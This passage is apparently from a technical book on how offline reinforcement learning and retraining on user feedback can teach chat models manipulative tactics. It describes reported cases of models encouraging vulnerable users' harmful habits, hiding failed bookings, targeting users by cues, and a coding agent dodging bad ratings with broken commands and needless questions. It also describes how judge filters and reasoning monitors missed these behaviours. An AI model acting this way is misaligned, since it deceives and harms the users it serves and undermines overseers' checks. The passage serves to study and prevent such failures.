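Conservative Q-learning, the method of Kumar and colleagues, builds pessimism into the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

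$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim b}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

The squared term is ordinary Q-learning. It pulls the value of each logged action towards $y$, the recorded reward plus the value of the best next action. The term with the logarithm is roughly the highest value of any action in a given situation, so minimizing it lowers the value of whichever action currently looks best, whether or not the log contains that action. The term after the minus sign is the average value of the actions that the logging policy $b$ chose, and it raises their values back up. The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of both adjustments.

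If the values are in a table, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

for each logged action, with $y$ averaged over its entries. Here $\mu$ is the action's share of $\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, which is close to 1 for an action that looks much better than the rest. An action therefore loses value when the estimates favour it more than the logging policy did. An action missing from the log has no recorded target to hold its value up, so training keeps pushing it down. The reply about untrustworthy friends would drop out.

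Raising a worry is different, because the old system did it with 4 per cent of calm users. When raising a worry ties with a plain answer, $\mu$ is one half for each. The correction then subtracts $11.5\alpha$ minutes from the value of raising a worry and adds about $0.5\alpha$ to the value of a plain answer. After a small adjustment for the reassurance step, the tactic wins whenever $\alpha$ is below about 0.58. If the old system had raised worries with only 0.4 per cent of calm users, $\alpha$ would have to be below about 0.06 for the tactic to win. For a fixed $\alpha$, the correction depends on the tactic's share of the old system's choices, not on the size of the log.

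Conservative Q-learning is good at joining recorded steps. Kumar and colleagues tested it on mazes in which a simulated robot has to combine parts of recorded routes to reach its goal. On two medium-sized mazes it scored 61 and 54, while imitation scored 0 on both and no earlier offline method scored above 8. On two large mazes it scored 16 and 15, while imitation and the earlier methods all scored 0. Pessimism about single actions helped here, because an algorithm that keeps trying shortcuts that don't exist never finds the real route. The cooking agent of Hong and colleagues, which lured its partner with a plate, was also trained with conservative Q-learning.

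### Keeping a language model near its starting point

Developers who train a language model on predicted human reactions usually add a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_0$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for reply $y$. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of text on which the reward model was trained. Without it, training can settle on a few replies that exploit the reward model's errors.

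*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this objective:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of one reply against another by $\exp(\text{advantage}/\beta)$, where the advantage is the difference between their rewards. Suppose a manipulative reply starts with a probability of 0.1 per cent, and all other replies earn the same lower reward.

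| Advantage divided by $\beta$ | Probability after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 96% |

The penalty permanently rules out only replies with a starting probability of exactly zero, and language models give almost every possible text some small probability. The penalty therefore suppresses rare tactics that earn a small reward but lets through those that earn a large one.

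Suppose training on the invented log starts from the clone that raises a worry with 4 per cent of calm users and reassures three in four worried ones. With $\beta$ at 5 minutes, the advantage of raising a worry is about 6.3 minutes after subtracting the next step's penalty. This multiplies the odds of raising a worry by about 3.5, so the policy worries 13 per cent of calm users. With $\beta$ at 1 minute, it worries nearly 98 per cent of them.

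*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) tested what a policy can do within a fixed KL limit. A language model played a teacher, and a copy of the starting model played the student. The teacher earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token, but it became negligible once the teacher found a rewarding strategy, and a higher penalty kept the teacher from learning anything. They therefore gave the teacher a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. Ten nats are enough to make a behaviour certain even if its starting probability was 1 in 22,000.

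The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty answer from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The student soon went silent too. The teacher used most of its divergence budget in the first few turns. After that, silence added little divergence, because the starting model also tends to continue a pattern once the conversation has established it. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the budget, silence was at least as frequent. They conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence over a conversation, not the average per token.

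No person took part, and silence isn't manipulation. But the same thing could happen with an anxious tone. Once one alarming message has set that tone, further alarming messages may be penalized very little. Cohen and colleagues also point out that a system can stay close to a model of a trustworthy person without staying close to the person. A model trained to predict people has to give some probability to things those people would never do, because it can't rule them out, and reward training can increase that probability. They propose a starting model that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody yet knows how to build one at a practical scale.

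### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

The best evidence that pessimism can protect people comes from Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 16,000 policies for simulated robots with five offline algorithms, and gave many of the policies wrong rewards, which were all zero, random or reversed in sign. On many datasets these policies still did the task well, and a few did better than policies trained with the correct reward. A hopping robot trained on wrong rewards often stayed upright longer than it had under the policy that collected the data.

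The explanation is that each recording of the hopping robot stopped when the robot fell, so long recordings mostly show good hopping. A pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst about anything outside its data, so it prefers actions that keep it in recorded situations for a long time. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward it is given while staying within the recorded situations and actions. If every way of staying within them is good, a wrong reward can do little damage.

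If a company's log shows only considerate treatment of its users, pessimism is a safeguard. The log would contain few bad tactics for a reward for minutes to reinforce, and pessimism would keep the policy from trying new ones. Li and colleagues also deleted every log entry that carried a safety cost and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. In most tasks, the resulting policies had low costs and did about as well as specialised safety methods. Deleting the 400 entries in the invented log in which the system raised a worry would have the same effect, but the engineer would first have to recognise them as harmful.

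The protection gets weaker as a log becomes more varied. When several policies had collected the data, a learned policy could behave in many ways and still stay within the data, and wrong rewards did more damage. In tasks where all recordings had the same length, policies trained with wrong rewards at best did about as well as imitation. On one walking task, conservative Q-learning with wrong rewards failed almost completely. A large chat log contains the habits of many system versions and millions of users, so it probably resembles the varied datasets more than the ones with a single good way to behave.

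Li and colleagues did not study human logs, and they warn that a log's bias can also work against what the designers want. This could well happen with chat logs. A chat ends when the user leaves, much as a robot's recording ends when the robot falls, so an algorithm that favors long recordings for the sake of safety might learn to keep people from leaving, even without a reward for longer chats.

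The experiment also suggests a simple diagnostic, in which an engineer can retrain the policy with all rewards set to zero. If the retrained policy still raises worries, the cause is the log and the algorithm's pessimism, and changing the reward alone may not stop this behavior.

### Coverage works for any strategy that pays

Jin and colleagues prove that, if the penalty is valid, the learned policy $\hat{\pi}$ falls short of the best possible policy $\pi^*$ by at most

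$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The sum includes only the penalties along the path that the best policy would take, so the log can cover every other strategy badly without weakening the guarantee. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the general result that a pessimistic algorithm can compete with any policy that the data covers well. This result holds whether or not that policy is good for people.

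Suppose that worrying calm users and then reassuring them really does earn 12 minutes per user. The penalties along that path are 3 minutes for raising the worry and, half the time, 2 minutes for the reassurance, for an average total of 4. The learned policy can fall short of the 12 minutes by at most twice that total, or 8 minutes, so it will earn at least 4 minutes per calm user. A plain answer earns 5, so this guarantee alone does not imply that the policy manipulates anyone.

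With four times as many sessions of the same kind, the penalties halve and the policy must achieve at least 8 minutes. No policy can do that with only plain answers and referrals, so the trained policy has to worry at least three in seven calm users. When the highest-reward strategy is manipulative, a stronger performance guarantee also makes training more certain to find that strategy.

The strategy passes even though no logged session contains it, because the penalties apply to single steps. The log has many examples of raising a worry and many of reassuring a worried user, and no term in the formula counts how often the second followed the first. A stricter rule also lets the strategy through. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that many methods restrict the Bellman update to actions that the log contains for the next situation,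 and reassuring a worried user is such an action.

Long plans incur a larger total penalty because each step adds its own. Ten steps with 400 examples each would carry a total penalty of 30 minutes. This kind of pessimism therefore discourages long campaigns unless their reward grows with their length.

An engineer could extend the penalty to sequences by storing "worried on arrival" and "made worried" as separate situations. The referral would then be the only recorded option for users the system had worried, so raising a worry would be worth about zero after penalties, and the policy would answer plainly. But the same change would stop a support system from learning to calm an angry customer before starting a long repair, if no expert in the log had done both.

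*Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggests penalising a policy for reaching situations and actions that are unlikely under the old one. In its traffic example, a policy trained on a faulty reward makes cars stop indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. In the invented log, 11 per cent of entries involve a worried user. The manipulative policy would raise this to 38 per cent by making many more people worried. Penalising this shift would directly target the policy's effect on people, but it would also penalise a policy that improved their condition.

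### More data shrinks the penalty and leaves the bias

Uncertainty penalties account for having too few examples, but not for a hidden cause that affects every example in the same way. Suppose again that users who arrive worried keep talking because they have real trouble, and that users made worried by the system would stay only 5 minutes, so raising a worry is really worth 4.5. The table shows the estimates under the $60/\sqrt{n}$ penalty as the log grows and the mix of sessions stays the same.

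| Sessions in the log | Estimate for raising a worry | Estimate for a plain answer | True value of raising a worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 44,000 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 1.1 million | 11.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

With more data, the algorithm assigns more confidence to the wrong answer. A large enough penalty could still block the tactic by accident, but it would have to be about $124/\sqrt{n}$ in the original log and about $1{,}240/\sqrt{n}$ in the log with 1.1 million sessions.

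Jin and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case. It assumes that, given the recorded situation and action, rewards and next situations follow the same rules in the log as in the world where the policy will act. A hidden cause like the users' real trouble breaks that assumption. Pace and colleagues designed their delphic penalty for errors that come from hidden causes.

Conservative Q-learning with a fixed $\alpha$ would not become less pessimistic as the log grew. But its correction depends on how often the old system raised worries, which is unrelated to whether the 20 minutes are right.

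### Relaxing pessimism in recommenders

A very cautious recommender can keep showing people the same few things, so researchers have looked for ways to make recommenders less cautious. In *Reward Balancing Revisited*, Shu, Sha and colleagues (2025) train a model of users' reactions from logs and use it to train the policy. They keep a penalty for uncertain predictions but add a bonus for variety, part of which depends on the whole session rather than only the latest items.

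They compared their method with 11 others on public datasets. On KuaiRand, which comes from a short-video app, the results were as follows.

| Method | Total reward | Reward per recommendation | Recommendations per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 2.0 | 0.23 | 9.0 |
| MOPO, which is pessimistic about a learned model | 10.9 | 0.44 | 25.0 |
| Shu and colleagues, without the variety bonus | 11.3 | 0.42 | 26.8 |
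| Shu and colleagues, full method | 14.1 | 0.49 | 28.8 |

Most of the gap between the top and bottom rows can't be due to relaxed pessimism, because MOPO is pessimistic too and comes much closer to the full method. Practising on a model of users seems to matter more. The variety bonus accounts for a gain from 11.3 to 14.1. On a shopping dataset, conservative Q-learning trailed by much less, with 69 against 78.

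The results come from recorded datasets, not live users, and the measures are reward and session length. A policy that kept people watching by changing their tastes would do well on both. Variety may be good for users, but the bonus that encourages it also moves the policy towards sequences the log covers less well, where estimates of the policy's effects on people are weaker.

Another recent method relaxes pessimism while staying closer to the log. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine conservative estimates with an update that follows recorded sessions over several steps. They report less excessive pessimism and better results than one-step methods on standard simulated tasks. Their values also lie closer to those of the logging policy, which should weaken stitching. In the basic form of this update, a number $\lambda$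 between 0 and 1 sets how much weight goes to what actually happened next in the session, and the rest goes to the best known action. Before any penalty, raising a worry in the invented log is then worth

$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times \big(6\lambda + 20(1-\lambda)\big) = 12 - 7\lambda$$

minutes, since every logged session with a newly worried user ended in a 6-minute referral. With $\lambda$ at 0.7, that comes to 7.1 minutes, which still beats a plain answer. The two are equal only when $\lambda$ reaches 1 and the update stops joining sessions altogether.

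## Follow the policy through deployment and retraining

Once a service releases a policy trained offline, the policy's conversations can become the next log. If the service retrains on each new log, every run is still offline, but together the runs amount to slow online learning, because each version learns from people's reactions to the previous one. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a typical cycle, in which researchers deployed an agent, collected people's feedback on it, updated the reward model and trained a new agent.

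A service can run such a cycle without writing down a reward. Suppose people publish the AI texts they like and delete the rest, and a developer trains the next model on what they published. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that this kind of training is equivalent to a special case of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward that depends only on whether people kept the text. Nobody chose that reward, so it is hard to control, and it may conflict with the model's safety training.

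### What the second log records

Suppose the service releases the policy trained on the invented log. This policy worries every calm user and reassures every worried one. Another 11,000 users arrive, in the same mix as before. As in the earlier example of confounding, suppose also that people the system has worried stay only 7 minutes for reassurance instead of 20. The second invented log then looks like this.

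| User at the start | What the system did | Sessions | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Raised a worry, and the user left | 5,000 | 4 |
| Calm | Raised a worry, then reassured at length | 5,000 | 7 |
| Worried | Reassured at length | 1,000 | 20 |

The full sequence, which was missing from the first log, now appears 5,000 times. Sessions with calm users average 5.5 minutes, far below the estimate of 12. Retraining corrects the estimate, but a policy retrained to maximise minutes will still worry every calm user, because a plain answer led to only 5 minutes.

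An algorithm that uses one label for all worried users gets the estimate wrong, because it averages the 5,000 people who stayed 7 minutes with the 1,000 who stayed 20. It therefore estimates 9.2 minutes for reassurance and 6.6 for raising a worry. If the people whom the system worried had stayed only 5 minutes, raising a worry would really be worth 4.5 minutes, less than a plain answer, but the same averaging would still put it at 5.75. The shared label lets the algorithm combine the two steps, but it also hides any evidence that they work badly together.

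The second log also contains no plain answers to calm users. If a service trained only on its newest log, a pessimistic algorithm would therefore penalize plain answers as untried. The service can avoid this by adding the new log to the old one, as the researchers did in the 2022 cycle. With both logs, separate labels for the two kinds of worry, and the earlier penalty of $60/\sqrt{n}$ minutes, raising a worry scores 4.5 and a plain answer scores 4.4. Raising a worry is no longer rare enough in the data for the penalty to rule it out.

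Retraining can also bring back a tactic that pessimism blocked at first. In the version of the invented log with only 36 raised worries, the policy answered plainly. But chat models generate words partly at random. Suppose the released policy still accidentally raises a worry with 36 calm users in each round, and the algorithm gives all worried users the same label.

| Training data | Examples of raising a worry | Value of raising a worry | Value of a plain answer |
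|---|---|---|---|
| First log | 36 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| First two logs | 72 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| First three logs | 108 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

Penalties for moving away from a starting model can weaken over repeated retraining if engineers measure the distance from the latest version each time. If a reply's probability rose from 0.1 per cent to 2 per cent in one round and its advantage stayed the same, its probability would reach 29 per cent after two rounds and 89 per cent after three.

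### Users who catch on or leave

People's reactions can also make the tactic less effective. Suppose users get used to being worried, and the time they stay for reassurance falls by a tenth each round, from 7 minutes to 6.3 and then 5.7. The tactic reduces the total reward when that time is below 6 minutes, so the third round would show a loss, provided the log separates the two kinds of worry. By then the system would have worried 15,000 people. Complaints lower the tactic's value only if somebody records them and counts them in the reward.

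Users who leave for good may not lower it at all, because a log of sessions does not include people who stayed away. Suppose the same people use the invented service in every round, except that the 5,000 calm users who left never return.

| | Sessions | Total minutes | Minutes per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers to calm users | 11,000 | 70,000 | 6.4 |
| First round of worrying calm users | 11,000 | 75,000 | 6.8 |
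| Next round, without those who walked out | 6,000 | 55,000 | 9.2 |

The service has lost almost half its users, yet the average session is longer than ever. In the newest log, raising a worry with a calm user also looks better, at 7 minutes instead of 5.5, because the only users left are those who respond to it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that an algorithm causes in its own future data. A recommender can change who uses it or what its users want. In the paper's example, a media outlet's inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and alienates moderates, and a recommendation system may count this change in audience as an improvement.

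Krueger and colleagues also distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a learner can detect. A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks would benefit from driving away unpredictable users. If its training never shows how its choices affect who comes back, it will learn to do this only by chance. Offline training often hides incentives in this way, but they call this protection "potentially brittle" because a change elsewhere in the training process can remove it.

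They demonstrated this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting against its own previous move. By cooperating, the agent loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only its current-round reward, so it should always defect, and with a simple algorithm it nearly always did. Then they added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with slightly altered copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate. No learner was trained to maximize future reward, but those that happened to cooperate scored better, so population-based training copied them.

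A company does something similar by hand when it releases several versions of a chatbot, keeps the one with the best engagement and trains the next version from it. This selection could favour a policy that makes users more dependent, even if each training run optimises only the immediate reward.

One-step Q-learning sometimes failed the same test without any population. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It tended to repeat its actions, so it usually cooperated just after its earlier cooperation had raised the reward. This made cooperation look better than it was. The effect resembles confounding, except that the agent's own behaviour caused it. Logs from a policy that treats the same users the same way for months could contain similar patterns.

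Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, assuming that seeing an article makes people more interested in its topic and that people who like what they see come back more often. Recommenders with population-based training predicted clicks better, but users' interests changed faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically shrank to one type of user. To remove the incentive, they tried rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that any later benefit from one learner's actions would go to another. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

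### Whether retraining settles down

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that considers an applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. They describe retraining with the rule

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

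where $\theta_t$ is the current model, $D(\theta_t)$ is the data that people produce while it is in use, and $\ell$ is the prediction error. Retraining has settled when the best model for the new data is the one already in use. They prove that this happens if the error function is smooth and strongly curved, and if a small change in the model changes the data only a little. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

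A policy can be harmful even if retraining no longer changes it. If users the system has worried keep staying 7 minutes, and the service keeps its old logs and separate labels, retraining on each new log will again produce the policy that worries every calm user.

Perdomo and colleagues use a coin to show that the stable model and the best one can differ. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of heads is 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. Retraining moves a forecast of 0.5 to 0.7, then to 0.74, and eventually settles at 0.75, where the forecast matches the actual probability. But a forecast of 0.83 has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188. It overstates the probability of heads, but it also makes heads more likely, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

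Plain retraining doesn't find the exaggerated forecast because each round takes the data as given. An algorithm that accounts for its own effect on the data could find it. Reinforcement learning over several steps accounts for the part of that effect that appears within a recorded session.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when a model's influence is strong. In one example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them longer. Repeated retraining follows the rule

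$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

Here $f_t$ is the current prediction, $s$ is the part of watch time that does not depend on the prediction, $\beta$ is the strength of the platform's influence, and $\delta$ is a penalty on large predictions. If $\beta$ lies between 0 and $1+\delta$, the predictions settle at $s/(1+\delta-\beta)$. When $\beta$ is the same for all videos, the final ranking depends only on $s$, which might reflect quality, even if the platform's influence adds far more to watch time than $s$ does.

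The ranking can go wrong if some videos are easier to promote than others. Suppose one video has $s = 2$ minutes and $\beta = 0.5$, and another has $s = 1$ minute and $\beta = 0.8$. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 4 and 5 minutes, so the platform favours the second video, even though people would watch it less on its merits. With a penalty of $\delta = 1$, the predictions settle at about 1.3 and 0.8 minutes, which puts the videos in the right order.

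Hardt also shows how to measure $\beta$ from three successive models. If the predictions for a video are 2, 3.6 and 4.88 minutes and there is no penalty, the second increase is 0.8 times the first, so $\beta$ is 0.8. A platform that keeps its old models could use this method to estimate how much of its success is its own doing, as long as nothing else changed between them.

A survey also called *Performative Prediction* (2023) covers a model in which people lose trust after inaccurate predictions. Retraining still settles in that model if there is a suitable limit on how strongly people react. But when predictions strongly affect the data, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a single stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute. Most of this theory also concerns predictions rather than sequences of actions, so it is of little help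 in predicting whether a chat policy will learn to set people up for a later step.

### Training on thumbs from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly deployed and retrained chat models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on these with KTO, a method that learns from individual examples labeled good or bad instead of from comparisons, and used the new version for the next batch of conversations.

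They used four settings, with about 128,000 different openings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this | To say the booking worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users do it |
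| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In most settings the original model behaved almost entirely well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. KTO has no special method for exploring new tactics, so it depended on random variation in the model's replies. Slightly more indulgent or evasive replies got better ratings. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

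All users in these first experiments were gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Since this is unrealistic, the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, some described in background notes as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice.

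How the researchers chose training examples may help explain this. If they took the top sixteenth from all conversations together, gameable users could supply up to a third of the thumbs-up examples, although they made up 2 per cent of users. Real thumbs ratings could be similarly skewed if dependent users rate more often or more enthusiastically.

The researchers tested a model trained on 10 per cent gameable users by giving it the same user twice and changing only his character traits. The man had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared he would lose his job. When his notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take a small dose to get through the week. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it warned him about relapsing.

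The model could also learn from a cue unrelated to gullibility. In another experiment, half the users were gameable, and the notes about users differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. When nothing at the start separated the groups, it used the conversation itself but made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

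Someone reading a log might find the harmful replies without understanding why the model chose the users who received them. A model could also target people based on a trait that nobody thought to treat as sensitive.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into every round. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The examples presumably taught the model to behave well only in the situations they covered, while thumbs ratings still rewarded harmful behaviour with gameable users.

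The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a simple instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, filtering changed the model's tactic from claiming that failed bookings had worked to discouraging users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The judge still let many of these conversations through, even though it could see the failed tool call and had instructions stating that users could not see the call and that hiding an error was deceptive.

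The judge did better in the therapy and political settings. The conversations it passed were much less harmful than the model's average, yet training on them still produced a harmful model, possibly because the more indulgent replies among those that passed got higher ratings. Training would then make the model more indulgent, even past the point where the judge would reject its replies. Removing the worst examples from a log may therefore not be enough if the reward still favours what they had in common.

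Standard tests barely detected the change. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. Even models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the differences disappeared. Models trained with extra safety data appeared safer on the tests but still behaved harmfully in the therapy setting. The tests did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

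The researchers also asked a trained model to reason privately before answering. It nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had not included such reasoning. Stated reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence about intent. But a monitor that checks the reasoning for openly malicious plans would have missed most of these cases.

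These experiments used simulated users. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting harmful choices led to good experiences, which made users rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The experiments therefore show that retraining can find such tactics when the feedback rewards them, but not how often real feedback does. Each conversation had only one or two replies. With up to ten, training became unstable, and the researchers saw no significant increase in harm over the short version. They attribute this to the algorithm, but the experiment doesn't settle whether longer conversations make manipulation easier to learn.

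Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users have since had some of the same effects, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can also spread incorrect information to everyone who uses the retrained model.

### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs the loop very fast. *The Agent Learns to Dodge* (AI Beat, March 2026) reported that Cursor gives new versions of its coding agent, Composer, to real users and turns what they do into rewards. Cursor says this avoids the errors that come from simulating users. It collects billions of tokens (word fragments) per round and produces a new version every five hours.

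According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a summary of Cursor's account, users kept the agent's edits 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the agent also learned to avoid bad ratings without doing better work. It issued broken commands and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

This resembles the simulated booking setting, where the model avoided a task that would have earned it a bad rating. A needless question does little harm, but a programmer who thinks it is sincere doesn't understand its purpose, and would probably object if they did. The behavior therefore comes close to manipulation as defined here, and it arose with real users.

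Another Cursor loop had a benign result. Cursor trained its edit-suggestion model on whether users accepted the suggestions, and each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The company reports that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If people typed as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, so the acceptance rate rose mostly because the model left out unwanted suggestions.

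### Learning from recorded conversations

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) train on WildChat, a public log of more than a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. They work at Meta, which trained the chat assistant mentioned earlier on predicted hearts. They found that in 27 per cent of user messages, the user tried a request again and included feedback, while only about 1 per cent of messages expressed satisfaction.

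One of their methods has a model rewrite an unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message, then trains it to prefer the rewrite. The other summarises each user's past conversations in a profile, which a reward model uses to choose between new answers. Ten people preferred the trained models' answers to the original model's 73 to 74 per cent of the time. On a standard test of following instructions, the profile method raised the score from 21 to 78, but the same training without profiles raised it to 77. The profiles helped more in tests of personalisation.

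Profiles like these could also make targeting easier. Williams and colleagues' models needed only a favourite colour to target users, and a summary of someone's long-term habits contains far more cues. Jin, Xu and colleagues recommend going further and letting a deployed model keep learning from its own conversations.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on about 186,000 user reactions from WildChat. Because users rarely say they are pleased, the researchers also counted relevant follow-up questions as a positive sign. Like any reward for follow-up messages, this can also credit an answer that withholds information.

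They found that users often react badly when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, and they corrected 572 of the resulting labels, about 0.3 per cent of the data. With the correction, the smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal in 90.4 per cent of test cases, up from 28.5 per cent without it. The correction also lowered the model's score for preferring helpful answers when requests were harmless, from 97 to 72. A few hundred reactions can evidently change what a reward model favours. These reactions were easy to look for because refusals are recognisable. Users' thanks for a convincing lie would be harder to find because they look like any other thanks.

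Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model. They show the model the user's next message and compare how likely each word of the earlier answer is with and without it. If the user complains that an email is too casual, words such as "Hey" become less likely, and training reduces their probability. The score for a word $y_i$ is

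$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that word. After training on 14,000 logged conversations, a model with 8 billion parameters improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on the test of following instructions. With conversations that nobody had selected for useful feedback, it reached 50.7 and got slightly worse at maths and coding.

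The researchers tested personalisation only on simulated users. The model adapted within about 50 interactions, and it reversed its style when they reversed a user's preferences. They warn that users' follow-ups may reward evasive or misleading answers and that the method cannot distinguish harmless signals from malicious ones. Like thumbs ratings, the method also misses any harm the user doesn't notice.

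These three papers report gains mainly on benchmarks and in comparisons of answers, which can't show whether people who talk to a model end up with false beliefs or make choices they regret. Akbulut and colleagues measured such effects in experiments with conversations about public policy, finance and health. Running those experiments on successive versions of a retrained model would show whether its influence on people grows from one round to the next.

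## Audit the log before training

Engineers can inspect the log before every round of training. The five checks below follow from the mechanisms described so far, but none of them catches every problem.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record who chose the actions | Comparisons that a hidden cause may distort | Why people arrived in the condition they did | Nobody can explain why one user got a different response from a similar user |
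| Label tactics and compare rewards | Recorded tactics that pay | Tactics that pay only in combinations missing from the log | Flattery earns more than a plain answer in the same situation |
| Repeat by user group | Tactics that pay only with some people | Groups nobody thought to define | A tactic with no average effect earns a lot from one group |
| Count the examples of each step | Estimates based on a handful of cases, and harmful steps common enough to get past pessimism | Whether training will combine the steps | A harmful step has hundreds of examples, or a promising one has six |
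| Compare planned with logged reward | Strategies assembled from separate sessions | Strategies already complete in the log | The plan expects far more than any recorded response has averaged |

### Who chose the actions and what they knew

For each entry, the service should store which person or system version chose the action, what information the choice depended on, and whether the choice was partly random. For a chat model, that information includes its hidden instructions and any notes about the user. If the choice was partly random, the log also needs the probability of the chosen action, because methods that reweight old data divide by it.

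Engineers can seldom reconstruct missing information later, and even the conversations may be gone. Sharma and colleagues wanted to study trends over a year, but Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers had to use conversations that users had rated.

A confounder can also arise when engineers simplify a record. Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe a diabetes model, built from insurance claims, that reduces each patient's condition to a measure of blood sugar. Kidney function affects both the course of the disease and the recommended treatment, so a doctor may have acted on it, but the model leaves it out. Reducing a conversation to the word "worried" could also hide a confounder.

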